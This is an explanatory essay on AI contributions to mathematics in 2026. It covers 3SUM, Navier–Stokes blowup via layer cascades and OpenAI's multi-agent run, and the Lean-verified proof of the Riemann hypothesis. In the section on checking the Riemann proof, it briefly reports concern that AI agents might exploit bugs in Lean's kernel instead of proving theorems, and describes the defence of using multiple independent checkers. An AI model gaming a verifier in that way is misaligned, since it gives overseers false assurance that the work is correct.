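This tool was imported from the theory of matrix multiplication, which the two people who wrote the paper already knew well. They had tried similar approaches with a more famous set of identities, by Coppersmith and Winograd, and failed. They had the right general idea but lacked the right identity. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, call the approach surprising because people usually treat matrix multiplication as a black box and have rarely gained anything by modifying its internal workings.

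By mid-November, Chan and colleagues had a simpler algorithm for 3SUM, which uses only subtraction tricks and hashing and takes about five pages. It depends on an observation about skipping unwanted answers that other researchers had published in 2010, so the necessary tools had existed for years. They found it within weeks of learning that the 3SUM hypothesis was false, which suggests that belief in the hypothesis had been a large part of the obstacle. They also refuted a related hypothesis that Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open, about finding k numbers with a given sum, where k is any odd number from five up.

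### Do these problems resemble contest problems?

All three problems take a line or two to state, and a contestant could understand most of what they ask without reading research papers. Perhaps AI succeeded because they are unusually difficult contest problems. Andrew Sutherland made a related point in *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (Scientific American, February), saying that most Erdős problems stand alone and that solving one needn't have wider consequences.

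Problem 1196 is fairly similar to a competition problem. The model took 80 minutes, close to the hour and a half that an olympiad allows per problem, and the main argument takes a page or two. But unlike most contest problems, it led to a method that proves several other conjectures.

The other two resemble contest problems mainly in their statements. Victor Wang, another of the nine commentators on the unit distance proof, notes that even the shortened version assumes a graduate course in algebraic number theory. Chan and colleagues put the overlap algorithm alone at about 18 pages, not counting the reductions, which rely on many earlier papers. Sutherland's point about consequences clearly doesn't apply to 3SUM. Contestants also usually know what they have to prove, whereas almost everyone expected the opposite of the true result for unit distances and 3SUM.

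The length of the statement is therefore a poor guide to a proof's difficulty. In his comments on the unit distance proof, Gowers suggests that the difficulty is roughly the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k binary digits, a solver without them could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten digits give about 1,000 possibilities, and 27 give about 134 million.

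Gowers thinks an expert would have needed only a fairly short set of hints to solve the unit distance problem. The first hint is to look for a counterexample, and the second is to generalize Erdős's grid. The third, which Sawin suggested, is to try number systems of growing size while keeping the primes bounded. Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a theorem about distinct distances used several surprising ideas, and Gowers suspects that an expert would have needed many more hints to find it.

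By this measure, the other two results also look like short-hint problems. "Use the von Mangoldt function to choose the next divisor" would probably have been enough for Lichtman, and "try Schönhage's identity" might have been enough for Alman and Vassilevska Williams. The problems were still hard, since excellent specialists had missed these ideas for years. These cases suggest that the models are good at finding one unexpected idea and following it through, but they give no evidence that the models can develop a long series of ideas that depend on one another.

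The three results are also successes that people picked out afterwards. Even GPT-6 Astra usually failed on the hard Erdős conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom tested.

Gowers did not expect the limit on hints to last. In May he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians would struggle to dismiss as easier than expected. Litt was more interested in work that doesn't consist of stated problems. He wrote that many people in algebraic and arithmetic geometry work on programs rather than problems, and that well-known questions there usually need new theory instead of a clever argument. AI had so far affected that work very little, though Litt did not expect this to last long.

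## Navier–Stokes: a human programme and 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes problem had both an official statement and a programme behind it, so it fits both sides of Litt's contrast between problems and programmes. By 2026, Diego Córdoba, of Madrid's Institute for Mathematical Sciences, and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University, had spent years on a method that seemed to be getting close to an answer. Two groups using AI then went much further within a few weeks of each other. The case helps show what models can add to a framework people have already built, and how far the models can get on their own.

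### Smooth flows, singularities and outside forces

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. Pressure differences, viscosity (internal friction) and any outside force, such as gravity, determine how each small parcel accelerates. The Euler equations are the same equations without viscosity. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a *singularity*, or *blowup*, in which the speed at some point grows without limit within a finite time. Real fluids can't do this because they consist of molecules. Tao (2026) wrote on 3 September that an answer would not radically change how people model weather or climate.

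Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official version of the Navier–Stokes problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Statements C and D say that, in the same two settings, some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force lead to a blowup. Because C and D allow a force, they are not the exact opposites of A and B. An unforced blowup in infinite space would disprove A and prove C, since a force of zero is smooth, but a forced blowup there would prove C and leave A open.

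An outside force makes blowup much easier to arrange, because any flow solves the equations with *some* force. You can choose a flow, add up the other terms in the equations, and define the force as whatever balances them. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts from this observation. The hard part is choosing a flow that blows up while the force stays smooth.

A single changing number y illustrates this. Suppose we want y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time t = 1. At t = 0.9, y is 10 and is growing at a rate of 100. If the equation is

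growth rate = −y + force,

the force has to be 110 at that moment, and it becomes infinite along with y, so the force has done all the work. If the equation is

growth rate = y² + force,

the force has to be 100 − 100 = 0. Both large terms still become infinite, but they cancel.

A force is *smooth* if it has derivatives of every order. The function |x|^1.5 has a slope everywhere, but it is not smooth because the slope changes infinitely fast at zero. The official problem excludes rough forces because they could produce a blowup by themselves.

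### An infinite cascade of layers

Most researchers in the area used computers. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated an Euler flow in a cylinder whose two halves spin in opposite directions, and the flow appeared to blow up. Jiajie Chen and Hou later proved blowup in a cylinder with a wall, using rigorous bounds on the numerical errors. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Martínez-Zoroa instead used analysis without computers in his 2021 doctoral thesis, which made him and his adviser, Córdoba, unusual in the field.

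Their strategy is to build the flow in layers. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, writes the equations of motion as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the force. Suppose we already have a slowly varying flow u₁. Adding a rapidly oscillating correction u₂ requires an extra force

f₂ = N(u₁ + u₂) − N(u₁).

If u₂ can become large while f₂ stays tiny, we can treat u₁ + u₂ as the new starting flow and add an even finer correction. Repeating this forever gives a flow that blows up. The hope is that the total force stays smooth.

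The correction becomes large because the underlying flow amplifies it. Córdoba, Fuentes-Mesa and Martínez-Zoroa (2026) explain this in *A gentle introduction to the vortex layer cascade method*, using a one-dimensional equation that models how a flow stretches a spinning fluid.

1. Start with a smooth background that stretches everything near one point. If the stretching rate is 10 for one unit of time, the total factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.
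2. Add a ripple at that point with a height of 0.01 and a width of one millionth. The background multiplies both by 22,000, so the ripple ends up 220 high but only 0.022 wide.
3. The ripple is now much stronger than the background and stretches the fluid near the point much faster. Add a smaller ripple for it to amplify.
4. Each layer needs less time than the one before. If the stages last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one unit of time.

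The force has to make up for three errors. First, the calculation assumes the background stretches everything evenly, which is only approximately true. Second, the ripple disturbs the background. Third, the ripple acts on itself. Making the ripple very narrow reduces the first error, and making it oscillate very fast cancels the main part of the third. Extra terms called correctors can remove the largest remaining pieces of the other two.

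Even if the force for each layer is smooth, the total may be rough. Suppose each new layer requires a force a tenth as high as the last, but oscillating 100 times as fast. The heights then have a finite sum, but the slopes grow tenfold with each layer.

By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved blowup for the Euler equations with a rough force. The force could be differentiated once, and its derivative varied slightly more abruptly than a square root does near zero. With Fan Zheng, they extended the method to a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, again with a rough force, in *Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations* (2024). For a simpler equation, for a fluid seeping through a porous material such as sand, they used better and better corrections to make the force smooth in space. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time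 Smooth Forcing* (2026) later made it smooth in time too.

The framework and the route therefore existed before AI models contributed significantly. The missing piece was a cascade with a smooth total force, first for Euler and then for Navier–Stokes with full viscosity. As with Viazovska's function for sphere packing, specialists could say fairly precisely what they needed but did not know how to construct it.

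### A slow year and a fast month

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic set out to supply this piece using language models. They collaborated privately, outside any arrangement between their employers. They mainly used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and used GPT-6 Astra only to write up and check arguments.

For most of a year they made slow progress, working through the literature, improving preliminary results and eventually finding a smooth force for the porous-medium equation. Then on 15 August 2026 they obtained blowup with smooth forcing for both the Euler equations and the Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid whose density varies. Lean verified the proof on 22 August.

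A language model had written the first version, which Buckmaster called the most horrendous proof he had ever read. The two of them spent the next weeks trying to understand it and make it readable. When they released their three papers on 7 September, sooner than planned, Buckmaster apologized for the Euler paper and described it as "AI slop". They also believed they had a proof of blowup for Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but Lean had not finished checking it.

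Buckmaster wrote that the basic idea of the programme belonged to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and that neither he, Alpöge nor a language model had proposed it. He and Alpöge had used models to complete it. He thought Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, and Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. But Buckmaster thought the important news was that one mathematician and a model could now do all this work in a month.

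This fits Yu Deng's prediction that people would supply the frameworks and AI some of the technical details, although "technical details" may understate what AI contributed. Tao credits Alpöge and Buckmaster with a variant of the older method that works for two more equations and would probably work for Navier–Stokes too. Finding that variant took more than filling in routine steps, or Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would presumably have found it. Buckmaster's account doesn't show how much of the idea came from a model rather than from the two people directing it.

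### OpenAI's run

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that on 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They decided to try the new model on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones.

The model ran as a large team of agents, which could execute code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided the agents into groups, and they could message only others in their own group. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI suggested statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so some tried to prove smoothness while others looked for a breakdown.

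OpenAI also set some easier problems, including the unforced Euler problem, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. This persuaded the researchers that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to start from. Partway through the run, they switched the agents to a version of the model that had trained for longer.

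The groups tried different approaches. OpenAI later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and wrote follow-up prompts based on them. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, by Metz, likewise reports that the company's researchers passed key ideas between teams. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more hours to formalize and check the proof in Lean.

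| | Navier–Stokes | All problems in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Output tokens | About 130 billion | About 300 billion |

The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes averaged 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. The model that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis used 16 million tokens in a single session, so the Navier–Stokes work took roughly 8,000 times as many tokens.

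OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, though the internal model may cost more or less to run.

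Even this much computing would not be enough for a blind search. If each of the 10,000 agents tested one plan every hour and a half, together they would test nearly 600,000 in 88 hours, a tiny fraction of the 10 billion possible plans in the earlier ten-choice example. The agents must have been good at recognizing which plans to abandon, or at not considering most of them.

OpenAI announced no solution to any of the other five open Millennium problems. This is only weak evidence about whether the model could have solved them, because OpenAI took agents off them after the Euler result. The run used about 170 billion tokens on everything other than Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI hasn't said how many went to each problem.

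Published accounts describe how people divided the agents into groups and moved ideas between them. They do not explain in detail how the agents in the winning group shared the work, identify which agent proposed the main construction, or give the number of rival plans the group dropped. The proof itself is better evidence of how the problem splits up than these accounts.

### How the Navier–Stokes proof splits up

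OpenAI's solution is a spinning column of fluid that shrinks to a point. Fluid spirals inwards, speeds up as it approaches the axis, and escapes upwards and downwards. The column's radius shrinks like the square root of the time remaining, and its height shrinks slightly more slowly, so the column becomes more slender. Whenever the remaining time falls by a factor of 10,000, the radius falls by a factor of 100 and the greatest speeds rise slightly more than 100-fold. The energy in the column still tends to zero because the volume shrinks so quickly.

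The proof has four main parts.

1. *The core and the exterior.* Near the axis, the fast-moving fluid satisfies the main terms of the equations. Far from the axis, the fluid simply circles, more slowly at greater distances, and needs no outside force.
2. *The gap.* The core and the exterior don't fit together. In the ring-shaped region between them, the flow would need a force that becomes infinite.
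3. *The pulses.* Small, rapidly oscillating pulses in this region move momentum to where it is missing. A tiny force starts each pulse, the surrounding flow amplifies it, and viscosity eventually damps it.
4. *The corrections.* Further adjustments remove the remaining errors until the force is smooth right up to the singularity.

The pulses can move momentum even though their velocities average to zero. Suppose fluid moves outwards at speed 1 while spinning 1 faster than its surroundings, then moves inwards at speed 1 while spinning 1 slower. Each velocity averages to zero, but their product is 1 × 1 = 1 in the first case and (−1) × (−1) = 1 in the second, so both movements carry spin outwards. The proof uses two families of pulses because they must supply the right amounts of both spin and upward momentum.

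Zhen Lei of Fudan University and Xiao Ren have since reworked the proof. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) presents the first half in a more accessible form. It calls OpenAI's work a major advance and claims no original contribution. Their later paper, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), simplifies both the background flow and the pulses. It keeps two ideas that it credits to OpenAI. The first is a set of conditions under which two families of pulses can fill the gap. The second concerns five running totals, taken outwards from the axis, which must have the right values for the parts of the flow to fit together. Changing the flow in one place disturbs these totals, and OpenAI's proof cancels all five disturbances nearby so that the change doesn't spread.

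That second idea makes the proof much easier to split up. If every change to the core affected the whole exterior, nobody could settle one part before the other.

The three results in the previous section could have come from models that find one unexpected idea and follow it through. Navier–Stokes is harder to explain this way. The pulses depend on the shape of the background, the background has to leave a gap that pulses can fill, and the corrections must not spoil either. OpenAI's paper is 166 pages long, and even the simplified version is over 100. An expert would probably need a much longer list of hints to reconstruct this proof than to find the walk for Erdős problem 1196. The proof is the best evidence so far that AI systems can develop a series of interdependent ideas, although it took thousands of agents.

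The proof also contained many smaller steps, and GPT-6 Astra formalized them all in less than a day. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares this with a rule of thumb that gives 132,800 person-hours for a paper of that length, or about 66 years of full-time work. However, the rule predates current tools by many years.

Mathematicians can check a proof without learning much from it. Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians had not gained much from the solution. Tao had worried about this beforehand, writing on 3 September that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Lei and Ren's work suggests that specialists can still extract the ideas, but the pair had to write hundreds of pages to do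 it.

### How much came from the older programme?

Quanta Magazine writes that both AI efforts relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Buckmaster clearly did, since all three of their papers use the layer cascade, as Córdoba and colleagues confirm. It is less clear whether OpenAI's two proofs rely heavily on that work.

Its Euler proof does look like a relative of the cascade. In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, each flow is a "parent" that amplifies a small packet of waves. Together they make a "child", which becomes the next parent. The speeds in a packet can be tiny even if they change abruptly from place to place. If the waves are 1,000 times finer, speeds 1,000 times smaller give the same rate of change, and that rate amplifies the next packet. The paper cites Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for using one layer to amplify another. The main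 difference is that OpenAI's method adjusts the starting flow to make the waves grow, so it needs no outside force.

The background in the Navier–Stokes proof blows up even without the pulses, whereas the cascade blows up only because each layer amplifies the next. The pulses grow from tiny seeds by drawing energy from the flow beneath them, much as the layers do, but their purpose is to cancel an error. The paper's account of earlier work doesn't mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. However, according to Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told reporters that the Navier–Stokes method was similar to Alpöge and Buckmaster's and that the Euler proof used a different method. Judging by the papers, the Euler proof seems closer to the cascade.

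The agents probably had access to the older programme, because they could read stored web pages and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their papers openly. If the agents drew on those papers, as any mathematician would have, the framework was not entirely their own.

### The dispute over who chose the forced route

Statements C and D allow an outside force, and few people were working on them. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how the company's model came to take that route.

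Buckmaster spoke to OpenAI researchers twice on 6 September. By his account, they first told him that the model had been given only the problem statement. During the calls, he learned that a team had been involved. The team had started on the unforced problem, tried several things, set the model easier problems such as Euler, and used Codex to write the prompt he had seen. He says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent the first prompt after information about his work with Alpöge had reached the company.

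Buckmaster found the word "forced" especially suspicious. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had opened that route, he and Alpöge had quietly chosen it, and he knew of almost nobody else pursuing it. He didn't believe anyone would arrive at it in a few days by giving a model the problem statement. Scientific American reports his allegation that OpenAI turned to forcing after learning what he and Alpöge were doing. But he also wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know whether the company had used his data.

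OpenAI says it gave all four statements to its agents and only later realized that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It also says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. OpenAI thought it unlikely that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine reports a further statement that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the previous two months could not have influenced the system.

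In both accounts, a team of people directed the run, the unforced Euler problem came first, and the work began after a rumour. The accounts differ on why so much effort went into the forced version. OpenAI's announcement doesn't settle this, because it omits how many agents worked on each statement and when they started. OpenAI says it offered to show Alpöge and Buckmaster all its prompts, which might answer the question if published with dates.

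The choice of statement was in itself a fairly small hint. Anyone who reads the official problem can see that C and D allow a force, and telling an agent to look for a breakdown instead of a proof of smoothness conveys one bit in Gowers's measure. Knowing that specialists had nearly solved the forced version would have been a much bigger hint, since it would have justified moving thousands of agents to it. The unforced Euler result gave OpenAI a separate reason to be optimistic about a breakdown, though not particularly about using a force.

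None of this would explain where the shrinking column and its pulses came from. If OpenAI's account is accurate, people chose the problem, allocated computing power and helped circulate the agents' ideas, but supplied no mathematical ideas. The result would then count as essentially autonomous, and Litt's forecast that no AI would autonomously solve a Millennium problem within ten years would already have failed.

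### Blowup without a force

The forced result was the first proof of one of the four official statements, but it left open the question many mathematicians cared about more. In October, *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) removed the force from the porous-medium problem. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster removed it from Navier–Stokes. The same day, they and Matei Coiculescu released a readable proof of unforced blowup for Euler, and Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

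| Equation | Rough force | Smooth force | No force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, 2023 | Alpöge and Buckmaster, August 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026; Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, November 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes, weakened viscosity | Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, 2024 | | |
| Navier–Stokes | | OpenAI, September 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November 2026 |

Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily for both of their November proofs, and both have versions in Lean. The Navier–Stokes paper is 79 pages long, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*. Its strategy, which is different from the layer cascade, is to use a computer to find a flow that almost solves the equations and blows up, and then to prove that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and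 the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this strategy as one of the expected paths to the result.

The approximate flow is *discretely self-similar*, meaning it repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales. For example, each time the time remaining falls to a quarter, the flow might look the same as before but half the size and twice as fast. A flow that kept exactly the same shape as it shrank would be simpler, but earlier theorems had ruled out the most natural examples. A discretely self-similar flow avoids this obstacle because its shape changes between repetitions.

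Perturbation theory then turns the approximation into an exact solution. The square root of 2 is a simple example. A calculator might give 1.414, whose square is 1.999396, about 0.0006 too small. Above 1.414, the square grows at least 2.8 times as fast as the number. An exact root must therefore lie between 1.414 and 1.414 + 0.0006/2.8, which is about 1.4142. This proves that an exact root exists, even though the starting guess was inexact.

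For Navier–Stokes, the unknown is a whole flow instead of one number. The proof has to bound both the error in the computed flow and how much the equations magnify it. If the error is small enough for that magnification, an exact flow exists close to the computed one and blows up in the same way.

People had therefore decided what kind of object to look for before the models helped to find it. The unforced proof comes closer than OpenAI's to having people choose the route and AI do most of the work. But an approximate solution is useful only if it is good enough for the second step, and an expected plan can go uncompleted for years because nobody can find such a solution. Tao finds the proof's general strategy clear but thinks the paper needs more work to read like a professionally written proof.

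## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof of 17 million lines

Specialists can at least follow the plan of Alpöge and Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes paper. On the day that paper appeared, 20 November 2026, Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page announcement, but no paper. The proof is correct, but Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that three days later nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from start to finish. It is therefore hard to tell whether the proof contains a new framework.

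### What the hypothesis claims

A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates the number of primes up to x. For a million it gives about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. For a trillion it is off by about 38,000, out of 37.6 billion primes. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √x, which is a thousand in the first case and a million in the second.

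In 1859 Bernhard Riemann traced these errors to the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and it extends to nearly all complex numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Each of those other zeros adds a wave to the error that grows roughly like x^β, where β is the zero's real part. The Riemann hypothesis is that β is exactly 1/2 for all of them. The waves would then grow as slowly as possible, because for every such zero there is another with real part 1 − β. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

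Alpöge also proved the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions to study the primes in a sequence such as 7, 17, 27, 37, just as they use the zeta function to study all primes.

### Why many people expected new mathematics

Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement about curves over finite fields. It concerns how many solutions an equation such as y² = x³ + 1 has modulo a prime. One proof, due to Sergei Stepanov, uses *multiplicity*. The polynomial (x − 1)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 1, because its first two derivatives are zero there too. Counted with multiplicity, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros. If you can build such a polynomial with a zero of multiplicity 10 at every solution of the equation, there are at most 10 solutions.

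Nobody knew how to copy this argument for the original hypothesis, because multiplicity depends on derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. Some mathematicians had long hoped to find a new kind of geometry in which the whole numbers behave like a curve, so Tao was not alone in expecting a problem like this to need new mathematics.

AI results earlier in the year did not change many minds. In August an unreleased version of Claude proved something new about the zeta function, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself. An OpenAI model then proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from real part 1. Specialists were able to unpack that proof, according to Quanta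 Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Yet Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* recalls that in October Tao still thought the full hypothesis was beyond current AI, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution in about 2035, though as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

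### Who chose the strategy

Alpöge says he chose the general approach. He had two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified "toy" setting, and he steered the work towards a similar situation in number theory. Claude then took over more and more of the work, and he writes that near the end it "far outpaced me".

Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. An *automorphic form* is a highly symmetric function, and a *theta lift* turns one such function into another with different symmetries. The plan was to use a chain of theta lifts where Stepanov used derivatives, with each lift taking the place of one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million.

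In a summary, Maier credits Claude with the whole idea of the chain. Alpöge is less specific in the passage Mowshowitz reproduces, which says that earlier ideas "led us" to examine such chains and credits Claude with the length. But choosing the length still means choosing a route, because the length determines what the solver has to build. Alpöge adds that there were tens of such moments. If most of them were necessary, an expert would need far more hints to reconstruct this proof than to find the unit distance counterexample.

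The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, according to the timeline Claude compiled in the announcement. Mowshowitz reports that the first entry is a determinant OpenAI had announced that day. Alpöge writes that he recognized one of OpenAI's arguments as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. A rival company's model may therefore have supplied part of the starting point, although it took a number theorist to see the resemblance to Stepanov's method.

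Alpöge supplied mathematical ideas as well as the problem, so the result was not autonomous. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a series of dispatches on AI and mathematics, says the proof seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. It therefore doesn't count against Litt's forecast, which was about AI working alone. But it also doesn't fit Yu Deng's division of labour very well. Alpöge admits he has little mastery of the kind of automorphic forms used in the later steps, and his account of those steps partly paraphrases a summary by Claude. He supplied an analogy, and the model seems to have worked out what it meant in a theory he didn't know well. All this rests on one participant's account, written within days of the event.

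### How to check a proof that nobody has read

The release consists of 175,187 files, which contain around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to Maier. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files, points out that two of them hold the whole claim, so finding out what the release proves takes very little reading. One states the generalized hypothesis in four versions. The other derives those four statements, and mathlib's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis, from theorems in the remaining files.

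Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. As listed in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the first is whether the theorem as written in Lean means what mathematicians take it to mean. The others are whether Lean accepts the code without errors, whether the code really establishes that theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The first was unusually easy to answer here because number theorists had vetted mathlib's statement of the hypothesis well before anyone had a proof. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof passed on all four counts and expressed "full confidence" in it.

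Buzzard's fourth question had become more pressing during 2026. Lean checks each step of a proof with a small core program, the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models got very good at finding bugs in such programs that year, and that people began to wonder whether an agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner hadn't seen any agent do this unasked. The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different programmers, on the assumption that they won't all share the same bug. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that three such checkers accepted the proof on the first day. One was Breitner's new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

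### What the length measures

The announcement mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, and that figure spread worldwide. Three days later, Alpöge said the figure had been a joke and conceded that his code was full of junk, according to Imperatrice (2026) in *« C’était une blague »*. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

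Neither figure measures how many ideas the proof contains. A week before Alpöge's release, for example, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, drew attention to a different Lean proof, which shows that the zeta function's zeros obey the hypothesis up to a height of 100 million. It runs to 240 million lines and took more than 240,000 hours of processor time, though the result was never in doubt. Each zero needs its own calculation, so checking more zeros makes the proof longer without adding a new idea.

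Alpöge's files are long partly because they have to prove background theorems that a paper would cite. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) describes a volunteer project that tried to map and shrink the code. It found that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds tools, many of them from established theories that mathlib lacked. The volunteers could find only about 8% to delete as unused, and the trimmed version never compiled.

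On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, posted a rewrite that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the rewrite passed every check, including checks by six different kernels.

| Lean proof | Approximate lines |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, only up to height 100 million | 240 million |
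| Riemann hypothesis and generalization, original | 17 million |
| Fermat's last theorem | 13 million |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | 120,000 |
| Riemann hypothesis and generalization, shortened | 76,000 |
| Sphere packing in 8 dimensions, shortened | 60,000 |

The shortened proof is less than a two-hundredth of the length of the original. If the 6.6% is a share of lines, the original's final argument alone took more than a million lines, about 15 times as many as the entire new version, including its background theory. Most of the first proof was therefore avoidable, as Alpöge had guessed. Sernau's team also wrote a longer edition for people to learn from, with explanations and about 300,000 lines of code.

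### What readers have found in it

On the first day Tao wrote that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Arithmetic geometry studies equations in whole numbers and fractions through the shapes they define. The Langlands program is a large collection of theorems and conjectures that link such equations to automorphic forms. Wiles proved one of these links in his proof of Fermat's last theorem. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

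The overall plan is much simpler than that suggests. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into three steps.

1. *A ceiling.* Find an upper limit for a certain sum over the primes.
2. *No zeros on the right.* Show that a zero with real part above 1/2 would break through the ceiling.
3. *Reflection.* The zeros come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1, so if none lies to the right of 1/2, none lies to the left.

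The sum uses the von Mangoldt function from the proof of Erdős problem 1196, which equals log p at powers of a prime p and zero elsewhere. Each term is the function's value at n multiplied by y/n − 1, and the sum includes every positive integer n up to y. For y = 1,000,000 the total should be about 12.24 million, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that the true value is within 50 of the exact prediction.

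A zero with real part 0.6 would make the total swing above and below its prediction by amounts that grow like y^0.6. Because the swings go both ways, an upper bound is enough to rule them out. The proof gives an upper bound of y^(1/2 + 9ε) for a combination of such sums, where ε can be as small as you like. With ε = 0.01 the bound is y^0.59, which excludes a zero with real part 0.6, and a smaller ε excludes a zero with real part closer to 1/2. The bound only has to hold throughout some stretches from Y to Y^1.5, such as 10,000 to a million, as long as there are such stretches arbitrarily far out.

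The second and third steps are well-understood analysis, and the guide's maintainers have separately verified in Lean that the hypothesis follows from the ceiling. So nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses the chains of theta lifts and much of the Langlands program.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has examined that step in more detail. He wrote a 265-page draft, with the help of three AI systems, that explains the proof for the zeta function alone. The draft derives the ceiling from 13 hypotheses stated in classical language. It proves none of them outright, but it identifies which facts it takes from the Lean code.

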